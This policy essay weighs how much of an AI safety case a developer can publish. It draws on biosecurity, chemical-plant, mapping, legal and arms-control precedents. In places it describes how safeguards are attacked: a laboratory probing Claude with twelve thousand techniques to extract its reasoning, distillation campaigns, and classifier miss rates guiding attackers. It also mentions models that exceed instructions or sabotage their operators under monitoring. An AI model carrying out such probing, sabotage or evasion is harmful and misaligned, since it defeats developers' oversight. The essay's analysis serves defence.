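In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Scientists normally put the genetic sequence of such a discovery in a public database. Because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it, the team consulted federal agencies and published without the sequence, intending to release it once doctors had a treatment.

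Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, so the danger was smaller than it first appeared. That removed the reason for secrecy, and the sequence is now public. This case resembles coordinated disclosure more closely than the flu case does, because the authors made release conditional on a defence. Readers learned of the discovery at once and knew that the sequence had been withheld.

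However, withholding the sequence also made the alarming claim harder to check. Other specialists could have compared it with the sequences of known toxins and perhaps noticed sooner that the new toxin was less novel than it seemed. A developer's claim that its model has a frightening capability is similarly hard to check if the developer withholds the test. An external reviewer given the full safety case could repeat the test, and the developer could say in advance which defence would need to be in place before it published the test.

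### Three rules for hazardous information

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) discussed the flu papers and the withheld sequence in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They argued that existing security in biology suited dangerous materials better than dangerous information. A laboratory can lock up a sample and count how many people have handled it, but anyone who reads a method can copy it without leaving the original any smaller. They recommended three things:

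1. Scientists should anticipate the danger before they do the work.
2. They should ask how much the information would help both well-meaning and malicious people.
3. They should disclose it in whatever way gives malicious people the least advantage over everyone else.

An AI developer could apply the first rule to tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Before running the tests, it would decide who will see the results and what score would change that decision. This would make it harder to redact a result merely because it was embarrassing. The rule has limits because some dangerous findings are unexpected. The Congressional Research Service cites a worrying discovery in 2001 that came out of research on pest control.

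The third rule replaces the choice between publishing and withholding with the question of when to share information and with whom. In the milk case, the government could have given Wein the unpublished studies the previous autumn under a confidentiality agreement. His paper might then have been more accurate and less frightening, and the department might have had less reason to object.

### A patch before the paper

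A study of DNA screening followed this approach more closely than any of the earlier cases. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They made none of the proteins, so they could only estimate which designs would still be harmful.

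The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, confidentially alerted the makers of screening software and helped them develop fixes. The researchers published in *Science* only after the fixes had reached screening companies. On average, the improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The paper reports that roughly 3% of these could still get through, but it does not include the designs.

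The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, decides who may have the most sensitive data and code, an arrangement called managed access. It checks each applicant's identity, employer and purpose, and sorts the material into tiers so that people who need only the less dangerous parts can get them more easily. *Science* accepted this arrangement, although scientific journals usually expect authors to share everything others need to check a result.

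American officials had called a similar arrangement impractical in 2012. It was easier in 2025 partly because an independent custodian already existed and nobody had to renegotiate an agreement on sharing flu samples. The warning also had to reach only the handful of software makers who could act on it, whereas health officials in dozens of countries had wanted the flu results. The custodian has not had many years to prove that it can keep a secret or turn down a persistent applicant fairly.

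This is the closest precedent for publishing a safety case that includes a weak classifier. A developer could retrain the classifier, publish the miss rates, and then leave the prompts that had got through with a custodian. Other developers could test their own classifiers on them without making a private deal with a competitor. Disclosing the remaining 3% is also a useful example of candour, since readers can judge whether the figure is small enough without being able to exploit it.

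### American policy since the flu dispute

Under a directive from the 1980s, the results of basic research should stay open, and the US government should classify any that it must restrict. This leaves little room for publishing a redacted paper and giving the full version to selected outsiders. In the week of the second flu vote, the government introduced a policy meant to catch dangerous projects earlier. Agencies had to look for seven kinds of experiment involving listed pathogens and toxins, and agree with the scientists on how to reduce the risks. If those measures were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

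When the National Institutes of Health checked 785 projects under this policy, it found 10 (about 1.3%) that needed special care. Early screening can therefore spare most scientists from restrictions, if the list covers the right dangers. But if an agency makes security review before publication a condition of a grant, the research can lose its exemption from export controls, as the flu papers did. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the policy did not cover research without federal funding, and that the government paid for only about half of American basic research.

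The government broadened these rules in a new policy due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it was due, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for some of the riskiest experiments and required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. They missed that deadline. The order also called for a public record of dangerous research that would not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. National security and intellectual property are also two of the grounds on which AI companies redact their risk reports.

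Rules attached to research grants would have little effect on AI safety cases, because the leading developers mostly pay for their own research. Legislators would have to regulate the companies directly, as California and the European Union have begun to do.

### What carries over to AI

The biological cases differ in who could repair the weakness and how quickly, and each has a different counterpart in a safety case.

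| Biological case | Nearest part of a safety case | Who could reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Milk supply | A weakness shared by a whole industry | Many farms and dairies, gradually |
| Bird flu | A threat model with real scientific insight | Health officials, who could prepare but not remove it |
| Botulinum sequence | A dangerous capability with no known defence | Whoever found or developed a treatment |
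| DNA screening | Requests that a classifier misses | A few software makers, by an update |

Biologists have good reason to withhold some details for decades, because nobody can fix a pathogen the way a developer fixes software. Most weaknesses in a classifier need to stay secret only until the developer fixes them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a whole safety case as cautiously as the flu papers just because it concerns biological weapons.

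Some pages of such a safety case do contain biology, though. In a capability test, experts might explain which step novices usually fail and how the model helped them past it. An attacker could still use that explanation with a different model or a library after the company has fixed its classifier. Developers should treat those pages as biologists would treat dangerous research, and a biosecurity specialist is better placed than a software engineer to identify them.

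The milk and flu papers have been public for years without a known attack based on either. Advocates on both sides also cite this, but it is very weak evidence that publication was safe, because serious biological attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack of a certain kind has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and publishing a paper might raise this to 0.3%. The chance of twenty years without an attack is about 98% if the paper has no effect and 94% if it triples the risk. After those twenty years, somebody who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance that the paper tripled the risk at about 49%.

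Supporters of secrecy have the same difficulty, because if a journal withholds a paper and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether an attacker would have used it. The benefits of openness are a little easier to see, because somebody may cite a paper or fix a weakness it described. But as the milk case shows, it is hard to know whether the fix would have come anyway.

AI developers can get better evidence than this about everyday misuse, because people constantly try to get past their safeguards. A developer could publish a description of one safeguard, keep a comparable one private for a few months, and compare how often people try to exploit each. The count would miss attempts that neither safeguard detected. To find some of those, the developer could later search the same conversations with a better classifier, much as Anthropic did with its contractors' messages. This would show whether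 publication increases the number of jailbreaks, but it could not directly show whether publication makes a catastrophe more likely, since catastrophes are as rare in AI as in biology.

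## How secrecy has worked for safety documents in other hazardous fields

Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, American chemical plants reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter. By early 2000, no terrorist or criminal had ever caused a chemical release at an American plant. Officials deciding how much the public could read about these plants therefore had good data on the accidents that openness might prevent, but almost none on the attacks it might encourage.

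### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

After a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress required plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans that the public could see. About 15,000 plants filed one. A plan summarises how the plant prevents accidents, and four of its nine sections describe what would happen if prevention failed. For the worst case, the plant assumes it releases the largest amount it keeps in any single tank or pipe. It then reports how far the danger would extend, how many people live within that distance, and whether there are schools or hospitals there. The plant also reports this information for a more likely accident.

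The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered putting the plans on the internet, as many of its advisers recommended. The FBI and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could search the accident scenarios for a target without leaving a record. The EPA agreed to keep the four sections containing the scenarios offline, but officials worried that freedom-of-information law would force it to release them electronically. In August 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the scenarios for at least a year and ordered studies of the risk of posting them online and of whether disclosure would help prevent accidents.

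EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), which proposed new rules, summarised both studies. The Department of Justice called the risk of an attack "both real and credible" because the authorities had twice caught domestic terrorist groups plotting chemical releases in the previous two years. It divided the useful information into three groups.

| Kind of information | Examples | Danger if posted online |
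|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Distance, population, nearby schools, maps | Greatest, because an attacker could compare plants and choose the most damaging |
| How a release happens | The chemical, the quantity, a broken hose or pipe | Appreciable |
| Protective measures | Dikes and other barriers | Least, because attackers were unlikely to use it or could already find it |

An AI developer would probably reverse this order. Knowing that a dike surrounds a tank does little to help an attacker defeat it, whereas a detailed description of a classifier's gaps might be all he needs. Someone who wants a chatbot's help has less use for a list of targets, because he has only a few leading companies to choose from, but a table comparing how often each company's safeguards fail would direct him to the weakest. The 1999 act dealt with the same danger by making it a crime for officials to knowingly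 release a state or national ranking of plants based on the scenarios.

The EPA's study argued that disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. Its main evidence came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose 28%. The EPA conceded that other factors had contributed, though bad publicity seemed to have pushed some plants to act. The figures are only indirect evidence about accidents because they cover routine pollution.

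The study also found that people rarely use information that is hard to get. About 3,200 local committees held records on some 560,000 sites and received about 3,500 requests a year, or roughly one each. The public was at least 250 times more likely to visit an environmental group's website, which ranked polluters and explained the health effects, than to ask a committee for records. An AI company that provides its full report only on request would probably receive very few requests.

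### Reading rooms instead of the internet

The two agencies issued their final rule in August 2000. As EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) explained to the public, it worked as follows:

- Anyone could read the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms around the country.
- Visitors had to show government photo identification and sign in. They could see scenarios for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants near their home or work.
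- They could take handwritten notes but could not copy or remove anything.
- The rest of each plan went online, along with the less sensitive details of the scenarios.
- Anyone could submit an address to a lookup service and learn whether an accident might affect it. The service did not name the plant, but it told people where to ask.

At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 sets of scenarios. This limit made it hard to rebuild the database or search it for the best target, but someone who had already chosen a plant could read about it in one visit. The agencies relied on the identity check to deter such a person, reasoning that terrorists and criminals prefer to hide what they are doing.

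Residents lost the chance to read the scenarios at home, anonymously, and to compare large numbers of plants. Some reading rooms required an appointment at least three days ahead. People could still learn much of the substance, because each plan's executive summary stayed public and briefly described the possible consequences. Local officials could also describe a scenario in their own words, as long as they did not reproduce the relevant pages of the plan. But the EPA found that many officials were unwilling even to obtain the scenarios because they were afraid of disclosing something by accident, although the law punished only wilful disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million.

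The act remains on the EPA's list of laws, and the EPA's *Summary of the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief* still gives the act's two subjects as public access to the scenarios and flammable fuels.

A reading room limits how much a visitor can take away, so a developer might use one for the parts of an AI safety case that are dangerous mainly when someone compiles thousands of entries, such as complete sets of test results. The developer should keep descriptions of unfixed weaknesses out of the room, because a visitor could remember a sentence about, for example, a classifier's weakness in rare languages.

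### Maps after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies hurriedly removed maps and other location data from their websites, with little guidance on what to remove. The government's mapping and intelligence agency then asked the research organisation RAND to work out which data would really help an attacker. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, summarise the study, which had four steps:

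1. Specialists in targeting imagined a range of attacks on American sites and listed the information each would need.
2. Mapping specialists searched more than 5,000 federal websites and selected 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details.
3. The two groups met, and the targeting specialists rated how useful each dataset would be to an attacker.
4. The team searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites to see who else offered the same information.

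RAND found nothing that an attacker could not do without, and very little that was both useful and hard to find elsewhere.

| Datasets | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for study | 629 | 100% |
| Looked potentially useful to the mapping specialists at first | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful according to the targeting specialists | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |

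AI companies should pay most attention to the drop from 78% to 6%. The mapping specialists knew what the data contained but not what an attacker would need, and at first they greatly overestimated the danger. A legal or communications team that redacts a safety case may make the same mistake. People who break safeguards for a living would be better judges of which lines would help an attacker.

Agencies had already withdrawn 39 of the 629 datasets. These included all four that RAND considered most significant, but RAND gave the other 35 low ratings. It accepted that the withdrawals might have been prudent just after the attacks, but thought the agencies should reconsider them.

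The ratings were expert judgements that nobody could check against real attacks. Two of the four most significant datasets were behind passwords, so the researchers could not examine them. The study also left out what someone might learn by combining sources, so it did not test the mosaic argument. However, the team chose the datasets that looked most sensitive, so the share of all federal map data that would help an attacker is probably even smaller.

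One of RAND's examples was Houchin, an oil platform off the California coast. A federal website gave its location and the water depth. Removing that page would have achieved little, because sailors need to know where the platform is and their charts show it. A diving magazine had also described the swimming conditions around it, and a television series had set an episode on board, showing several parts of the platform in detail.

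The study reached a similar conclusion about nuclear power stations. Almost any phone book or road map gives a station's location, so hiding it on one website is pointless. But the researchers found only a few sources that described a station's detailed layout and where its key working parts were. In general, they found plenty of information useful for choosing a target but very little useful for planning an attack. They wanted agencies to examine the second kind most closely.

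The Department of Justice had been most worried about information that would help attackers choose a target. RAND saw no compelling evidence that attackers look for the best possible target, which weakens the argument for hiding comparisons between chemical plants. The argument still has some force, because the department had found that the data on consequences were not available elsewhere in such a convenient form. An attacker would have needed time and some technical skill to work them out.

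### The explosives maps

Glen Milner, who lived near a Navy munitions store on Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the Navy in 2003 and 2004 for data and maps showing how far an explosion there would reach. The Navy refused under an exemption for "internal personnel rules and practices". In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this exemption covers only matters such as hiring and pay, though it accepted that the Navy had a strong security interest in the maps. Congress then created a new exemption, under which the Defense Department must weigh the public interest against the likely harm and publish its decision. The department called the residents' interest legitimate but kept the maps secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*. Milner did get about 20 pages of other documents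 and fuller versions of some he already had. Together with public maps, these gave him a better idea of the danger.

### An accident report that the judge never saw

In all these disputes, the agency that held the information also had an interest in the outcome. The risk that this interest will bias the agency's decisions about secrecy is greatest when the information concerns its own mistakes.

In October 1948, an American B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire in the air and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Secretary of the Air Force refused, saying the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret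 equipment. He offered to let the widows' side question the three surviving crew members, except about classified matters.

The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so that he could decide whether it contained secrets. The government refused that too, so he treated negligence as proven and awarded damages. In *United States v Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned the award, set out how courts should handle claims of military secrecy, and sent the case back. The widows settled for 75% of the original award before the judge could reconsider the case, and he never saw the report.

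In 2000, a daughter of one of the engineers learned that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered the ones about the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details, and otherwise described the negligence that caused the crash. The families accused the Air Force of deceiving the courts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003, so the families began a new one to recover the money the widows had given up.

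The families lost in 2005, when a federal appeals court held that only clear evidence of intentional fraud on the court could justify reopening such an old judgment. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, examined the Secretary's warning against disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to refer to the secret equipment. Aldisert thought it more naturally referred to the aircraft, in which case the Secretary could truthfully have been protecting information about how a B-29 worked. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the original case.

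Aldisert also listed a few details from the report that might have needed protection, including the name of the electronics squadron in charge of the project and the mission's need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. He thought it almost impossible to know, fifty years later, which small facts would have interested a Soviet spy. This is the mosaic argument again, which is very hard to disprove in hindsight.

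The ruling established only that the Air Force's claim could have been truthful, not that the report contained important secrets. If the squadron's name and the mission's requirements were the only problem, the Air Force could have crossed them out and given the widows the rest. Removing everything about how the bomber worked would have been harder, because the widows needed to know what had gone wrong with it. The trial judge could have settled this by reading the report in private, as he had asked to do.

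The case is therefore better evidence of the need for independent review than of dishonesty by the Air Force. An AI company sued after an accident will be in the Air Force's position, since the same pages might help both attackers and the people suing it. An outside reader can at least say whether a redaction protects the public or the company, as METR did for several of Anthropic's. The widows' families had to wait half a century to see the report, and by then the courts were very reluctant to change the result. A developer that withholds an account of an accident should set a date for reconsidering that decision, early enough that people can still act on what the account contains.

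### Three tests and how AI differs

RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) summarizes the study's approach in three questions. Would the information be useful to attackers? Can they get it from other sources? Would withholding it harm legitimate users more than it improves security? Officials ask them in that order, so they can release most information without answering the last and hardest question. Only four of the 629 datasets clearly required an answer to it.

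How useful information is depends largely on how specific it is. Knowing that a power station has a control room helps nobody, but a plan showing the way to it might. Far more of an AI safety case would pass the first two tests than of the information in RAND's study, because the people who write it have inside knowledge and describe weaknesses they found themselves. AI developers will therefore have to apply the third test much more often.

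Safety cases in other fields also differ from AI safety cases in what they cover. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite some efforts to combine them. A safety engineer mostly deals with hazards such as corrosion and worn parts. Publishing the calculation that a reactor vessel is strong enough doesn't make the vessel weaker, so an engineer can often explain why an accident is unlikely and leave the guards and locks to another document. An AI developer can do the same when the hazard is an unintended error by the model, such as bad medical advice, but not when the hazard is deliberate misuse, because the safety case must then address how well the system resists attack.

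The second test, whether the information is available elsewhere, also works differently for chatbots. RAND's researchers looked mainly for other documents, but attackers can also probe a chatbot. A developer could check whether probing would reveal a particular weakness by asking skilled outsiders to look for it without reading the safety case. Hiding the weakness protects little if most of them find it within a day, but the description is close to unique if nobody finds it in a month. Details of internal monitoring would nearly always count as unique because outsiders cannot probe it.

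The third test requires deciding who benefits from disclosure. A family living near a chlorine tank can use the worst-case scenario to plan an escape route, press the plant for changes, or move away. If somebody used a chatbot to start a pandemic, almost everyone would be in danger and nobody could move away, so most readers can't do anything practical with a classifier's miss rate. They benefit only if publication makes the company improve, as the pollution database may have done. But unlike pollution data, which doesn't help anyone pollute, a published miss rate that embarrasses the weakest AI company also helps attackers choose which model to try.

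Some AI risks, though, fall on an identifiable group, as a chemical plant's risks fall on its neighbours. A business that lets a model operate its computers can limit what the model is allowed to do if someone has told the business that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions. The developer could warn those customers earlier and in more detail than the public, as the chemical rule gave people extra access to the scenarios for plants near their homes.

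## What a rival state could learn from a published safety case

American officials kept the chemical plants' accident scenarios offline because a terrorist might use them to choose a target. A foreign government or a competing AI company would read a safety case for other reasons. It already employs specialists, and often spies, so it doesn't need most of what would help a novice. It could still learn training methods that make its own models more capable, how the developer protects its model weights, how advanced the developer is, or which safeguards to copy. Copied safeguards might make everyone safer, but the rest would mostly harm the developer or its country. The harm from publication depends on how much of this a rival can find out anyway.

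### Training methods

A rival can copy much of what a model does without knowing how its developer trained it. One method is distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model to imitate them. The technique is ordinary when the strong model's owner agrees to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven laboratories based in China of distilling Claude without permission, typically through networks of fake accounts.

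Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the technology company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It believes Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen models, and also used Claude to help build its internal tools for developing AI. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But if the figures are even roughly right, a rival gains far more by questioning Claude than from a paragraph about training data in a safety case.

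Rivals can also find weaknesses in the defences against copying by testing them. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A published list of weaknesses would have made the experiment unnecessary, but twelve thousand requests is a small number for a laboratory that can send millions.

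A rival can't distill a model it can't query. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not made available to the general public. Secrecy about training therefore protects a developer most while its model is still private. It also protects methods that a rival could not infer from a model's answers, such as a cheaper way to train.

A safety case can usually leave out such methods. In the hypothetical weapons case, a developer that removed 40,000 papers from its training data could publish test results showing that the model lacks the knowledge, and keep the filter's design private. METR judged that readers lost little when Anthropic cut material, most of it commercial, from its February sabotage report. Trade secrets are harder to leave out when the argument rests on how a new model differs from an older one, because the reader needs to know what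 changed.

### Security around the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, which is worth more than an imitation. About two pages of Anthropic's February risk report cover the security of the weights, including a list of notable controls. Whether even two pages are too many depends partly on how spies work without published information.

Anthropic describes a hacking operation that it links to Russian state espionage. The hackers used Claude for much of the work and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. From it they learned the product's architecture, components and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' phones and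 laptops.

In a separate case, criminals used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic concluded that security through obscurity no longer works for anything connected to the internet, because AI helps attackers understand unfamiliar systems quickly.

None of these victims was a leading AI developer, and those companies may be much better defended. But the cases show that a capable intelligence service doesn't depend on published documents. It can approach staff and suppliers and, once inside, map the defences itself.

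A rival state that has to map a developer's defences needs time and may be noticed, so the developer should keep their layout private. It can still publish the general standard it meets, whether outside specialists tried to steal the weights in a test, and how far they got. A failed test theft is better public evidence of security than a list of controls, and less useful to a spy trying to get in.

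### How advanced the developer is

Once a model is on sale, a rival state can buy access and measure its abilities. Publishing the developer's own scores then adds little to what that state can learn, except where the developer tested the model with its safeguards off.

A rival state would learn more from publication when only the company's staff can use the model. Anthropic's risk reports also cover such models, and its February report mentions that the company uses new models internally before releasing them. A report on an unreleased model could show a foreign government how large the developer's lead is. That government might then spend more on its own programme or try harder to steal the model.

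A rival government that feared a sudden breakthrough might also be reassured to learn that Anthropic did not think Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. But it might equally suspect that the company was hiding its progress.

A developer could reveal less to rivals by reporting only whether a private model has crossed a danger threshold and publishing exact scores when the model goes on sale. An external reviewer could see the scores earlier. But if a model crosses a threshold for automated research, that is what the public most needs to know, and no wording could inform the public without also telling a rival what it wants to know.

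Companies also lose this kind of information by accident. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, an employee of a Chinese technology company, had asked for help with internal documents, which exposed the full specifications and strategic aims of that company's main AI programme to Anthropic, an American competitor. A published safety case would reveal that much only if it were written very carelessly.

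### Safeguards worth copying

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not the safeguards around it. Anthropic found in experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If rivals will have such models anyway, people everywhere are safer when those rivals also know how to build good classifiers. Keeping a classifier's general design secret may therefore harm the developer's own country.

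Knowing how to build a safeguard doesn't give a company a reason to use it. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes refuse harmless requests, so a company that cares little about misuse may ignore a free design. A government could also take a design meant to block questions about weapons and adapt it to block political discussion. Publication makes safeguards cheaper to adopt, but much of the motive to adopt them has to come from laws and customers.

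Strong safeguards also benefit the developer by deterring attempts to copy its model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, a model with strengthened protections in that area, but gave up. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards weaker. They found these easier targets without a published comparison of miss rates, but any such comparison should still wait until companies with weaker safeguards have had time to improve them.

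### When inspection exposes too much

Governments might want to publish or exchange safety cases to reassure each other, since each may fear that the other is building something dangerous or losing control of what it has built. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why it can be so hard to show a rival enough to reassure it.

They model a state that might secretly build weapons and a rival that might monitor it. The rival offers concessions in return for restraint. For the deal to last, the rival must have a good enough chance of noticing a secret programme, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If we leave out the small discount that the model applies to future gains, the state keeps its promise only when

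[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *qG* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the rival notices a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward for compliance that the state would lose, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of the programme. The state also loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because success becomes known at once.

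Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *c* is 1. The right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9*d*, so *d*, the rival's chance of noticing, must be at least 44%. If its spies and satellites give it only a 20% chance, it needs inspectors.

Inspectors also see other things, so the deal must meet a security requirement too. The inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep to the deal. If inspections become that revealing only when the chance of detection passes 60%, any chance between 44% and 60% will work. If they become that revealing at 30%, no level of inspection will work, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

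Without this side effect, some deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could allow enough transparency that the rival would be almost certain to catch any cheating. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame the failure of arms control less on secrecy about weapons than on the need to protect other secrets kept in the same place.

Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he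 had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in plain view, so spies could count them without anyone's cooperation. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused partly because they would have discovered how few supplies it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

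The superpowers solved the problem in one case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty succeeded after American officials narrowed the proposal. They planned to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

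Coe and Vaynman chose cases that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is clearly important. But they explain a few negotiations after the fact, and other explanations fit some of the same failures. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly puts willingness to make a deal ahead of the technical question of proving compliance without inviting espionage.

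In Coe and Vaynman's model, hostile aims don't prevent a deal, because even enemies save money by not arming and good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. This holds only if each side values the savings more than what it hopes to gain by competing. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive and lasting advantage may not. Better inspection methods would make a deal with such a government easier to monitor, but they wouldn't remove the larger obstacle, which is that it expects to gain more by competing.

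### Why a published case is a poor way to reassure a rival

A suspicious government can check little of what a developer writes in its own safety case. Suppose an American company publishes a claim that its monitoring catches 95% of its models' sabotage attempts. The Chinese government couldn't repeat the test or know whether the company had omitted a worse result. The company could add detail to make the claim more convincing, but each detail might expose a weakness or a trade secret, and the Chinese government might still not be convinced.

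Coe and Vaynman's idea of secrets kept together explains why AI is a difficult case. They expect inspections to pose less of a security risk where civilian firms own the sites, the press is free and the military is not involved. Leading American developers are private companies in an open society, which should help. But a developer may keep its most valuable secrets on the same computers that an inspector would need to examine. Some developers also work for governments; Anthropic's February report, for example, covers a version of Claude for government use.

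AI is even harder to monitor because it has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit competition over a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. An inspector can count battleships, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a medical assistant or a tool for cyberattacks.

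The missile factory's sensor suggests a better approach than publishing more. The two sides could agree on one narrow question, such as whether a model has crossed a particular capability threshold, and find a way to answer it that reveals nothing else. A reviewer whom both sides trust could read the full safety case and report only the answer. Coe and Vaynman say such third parties could ease the problem, as could better sensing technology and more open societies. But they warn that a state may doubt the reviewer's impartiality or fear that its enemy has infiltrated the reviewer, as happened in Iraq. The Chinese government might not trust an American organisation such as METR, even if the American public did.

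### Locks for Soviet weapons

A state can sometimes make itself safer by helping a rival, without any inspections. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take the example from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. They say sharing was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

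This avoided the transparency requirement. The United States didn't need to know whether the Soviet Union had fitted the locks, because it gained if they were fitted and lost very little if they were not.

The need for simplicity also limits the example. If engineers build a lock deep into a weapon, they may be unable to explain it without explaining the weapon too. AI safeguards also vary in how much a description of them reveals about the model. A company can describe a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights, or a classifier that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a better one, without saying anything about its main model. This would be harder for the safeguard that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which reads the guarded model's internal signals. The general idea is already public, but a working version depends on the particular model.

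The two technologies also differ in who wants the safeguard. A government has a strong reason to stop its own officers from firing a missile without orders, while an AI company may think a strict classifier annoys its customers. So sharing is most likely to work for safeguards that protect their owner, such as monitoring that stops a model from sabotaging the company that runs it.

### Where rivals could work together

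Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety research rival states could safely share. They warn that joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then consider four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A danger they identify |
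|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors in a data centre learn what security systems it has |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and standards) | A common definition of an AI incident | A state promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure (shared tools and computers) | An international computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful |
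| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Methods for getting the best performance in a test also improve the rival's models |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They base this on reasoning about risks, not measurement, and leave the benefits of each area to later research. They don't rule out work in the harder areas. For example, rivals could jointly test whether models produce biased or false content without revealing much about national security.

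The distinction between protocols and evaluations helps in deciding what to put in a safety case. Rivals could agree on the headings a case should have, what counts as adequate evidence and when a developer must write a new case, without exchanging any results. Test methods need more care, because the techniques testers need to find out how dangerous a model could be can also help a rival get more out of its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A developer could therefore publish what it tested and the result, and share an unusually effective technique only with reviewers.

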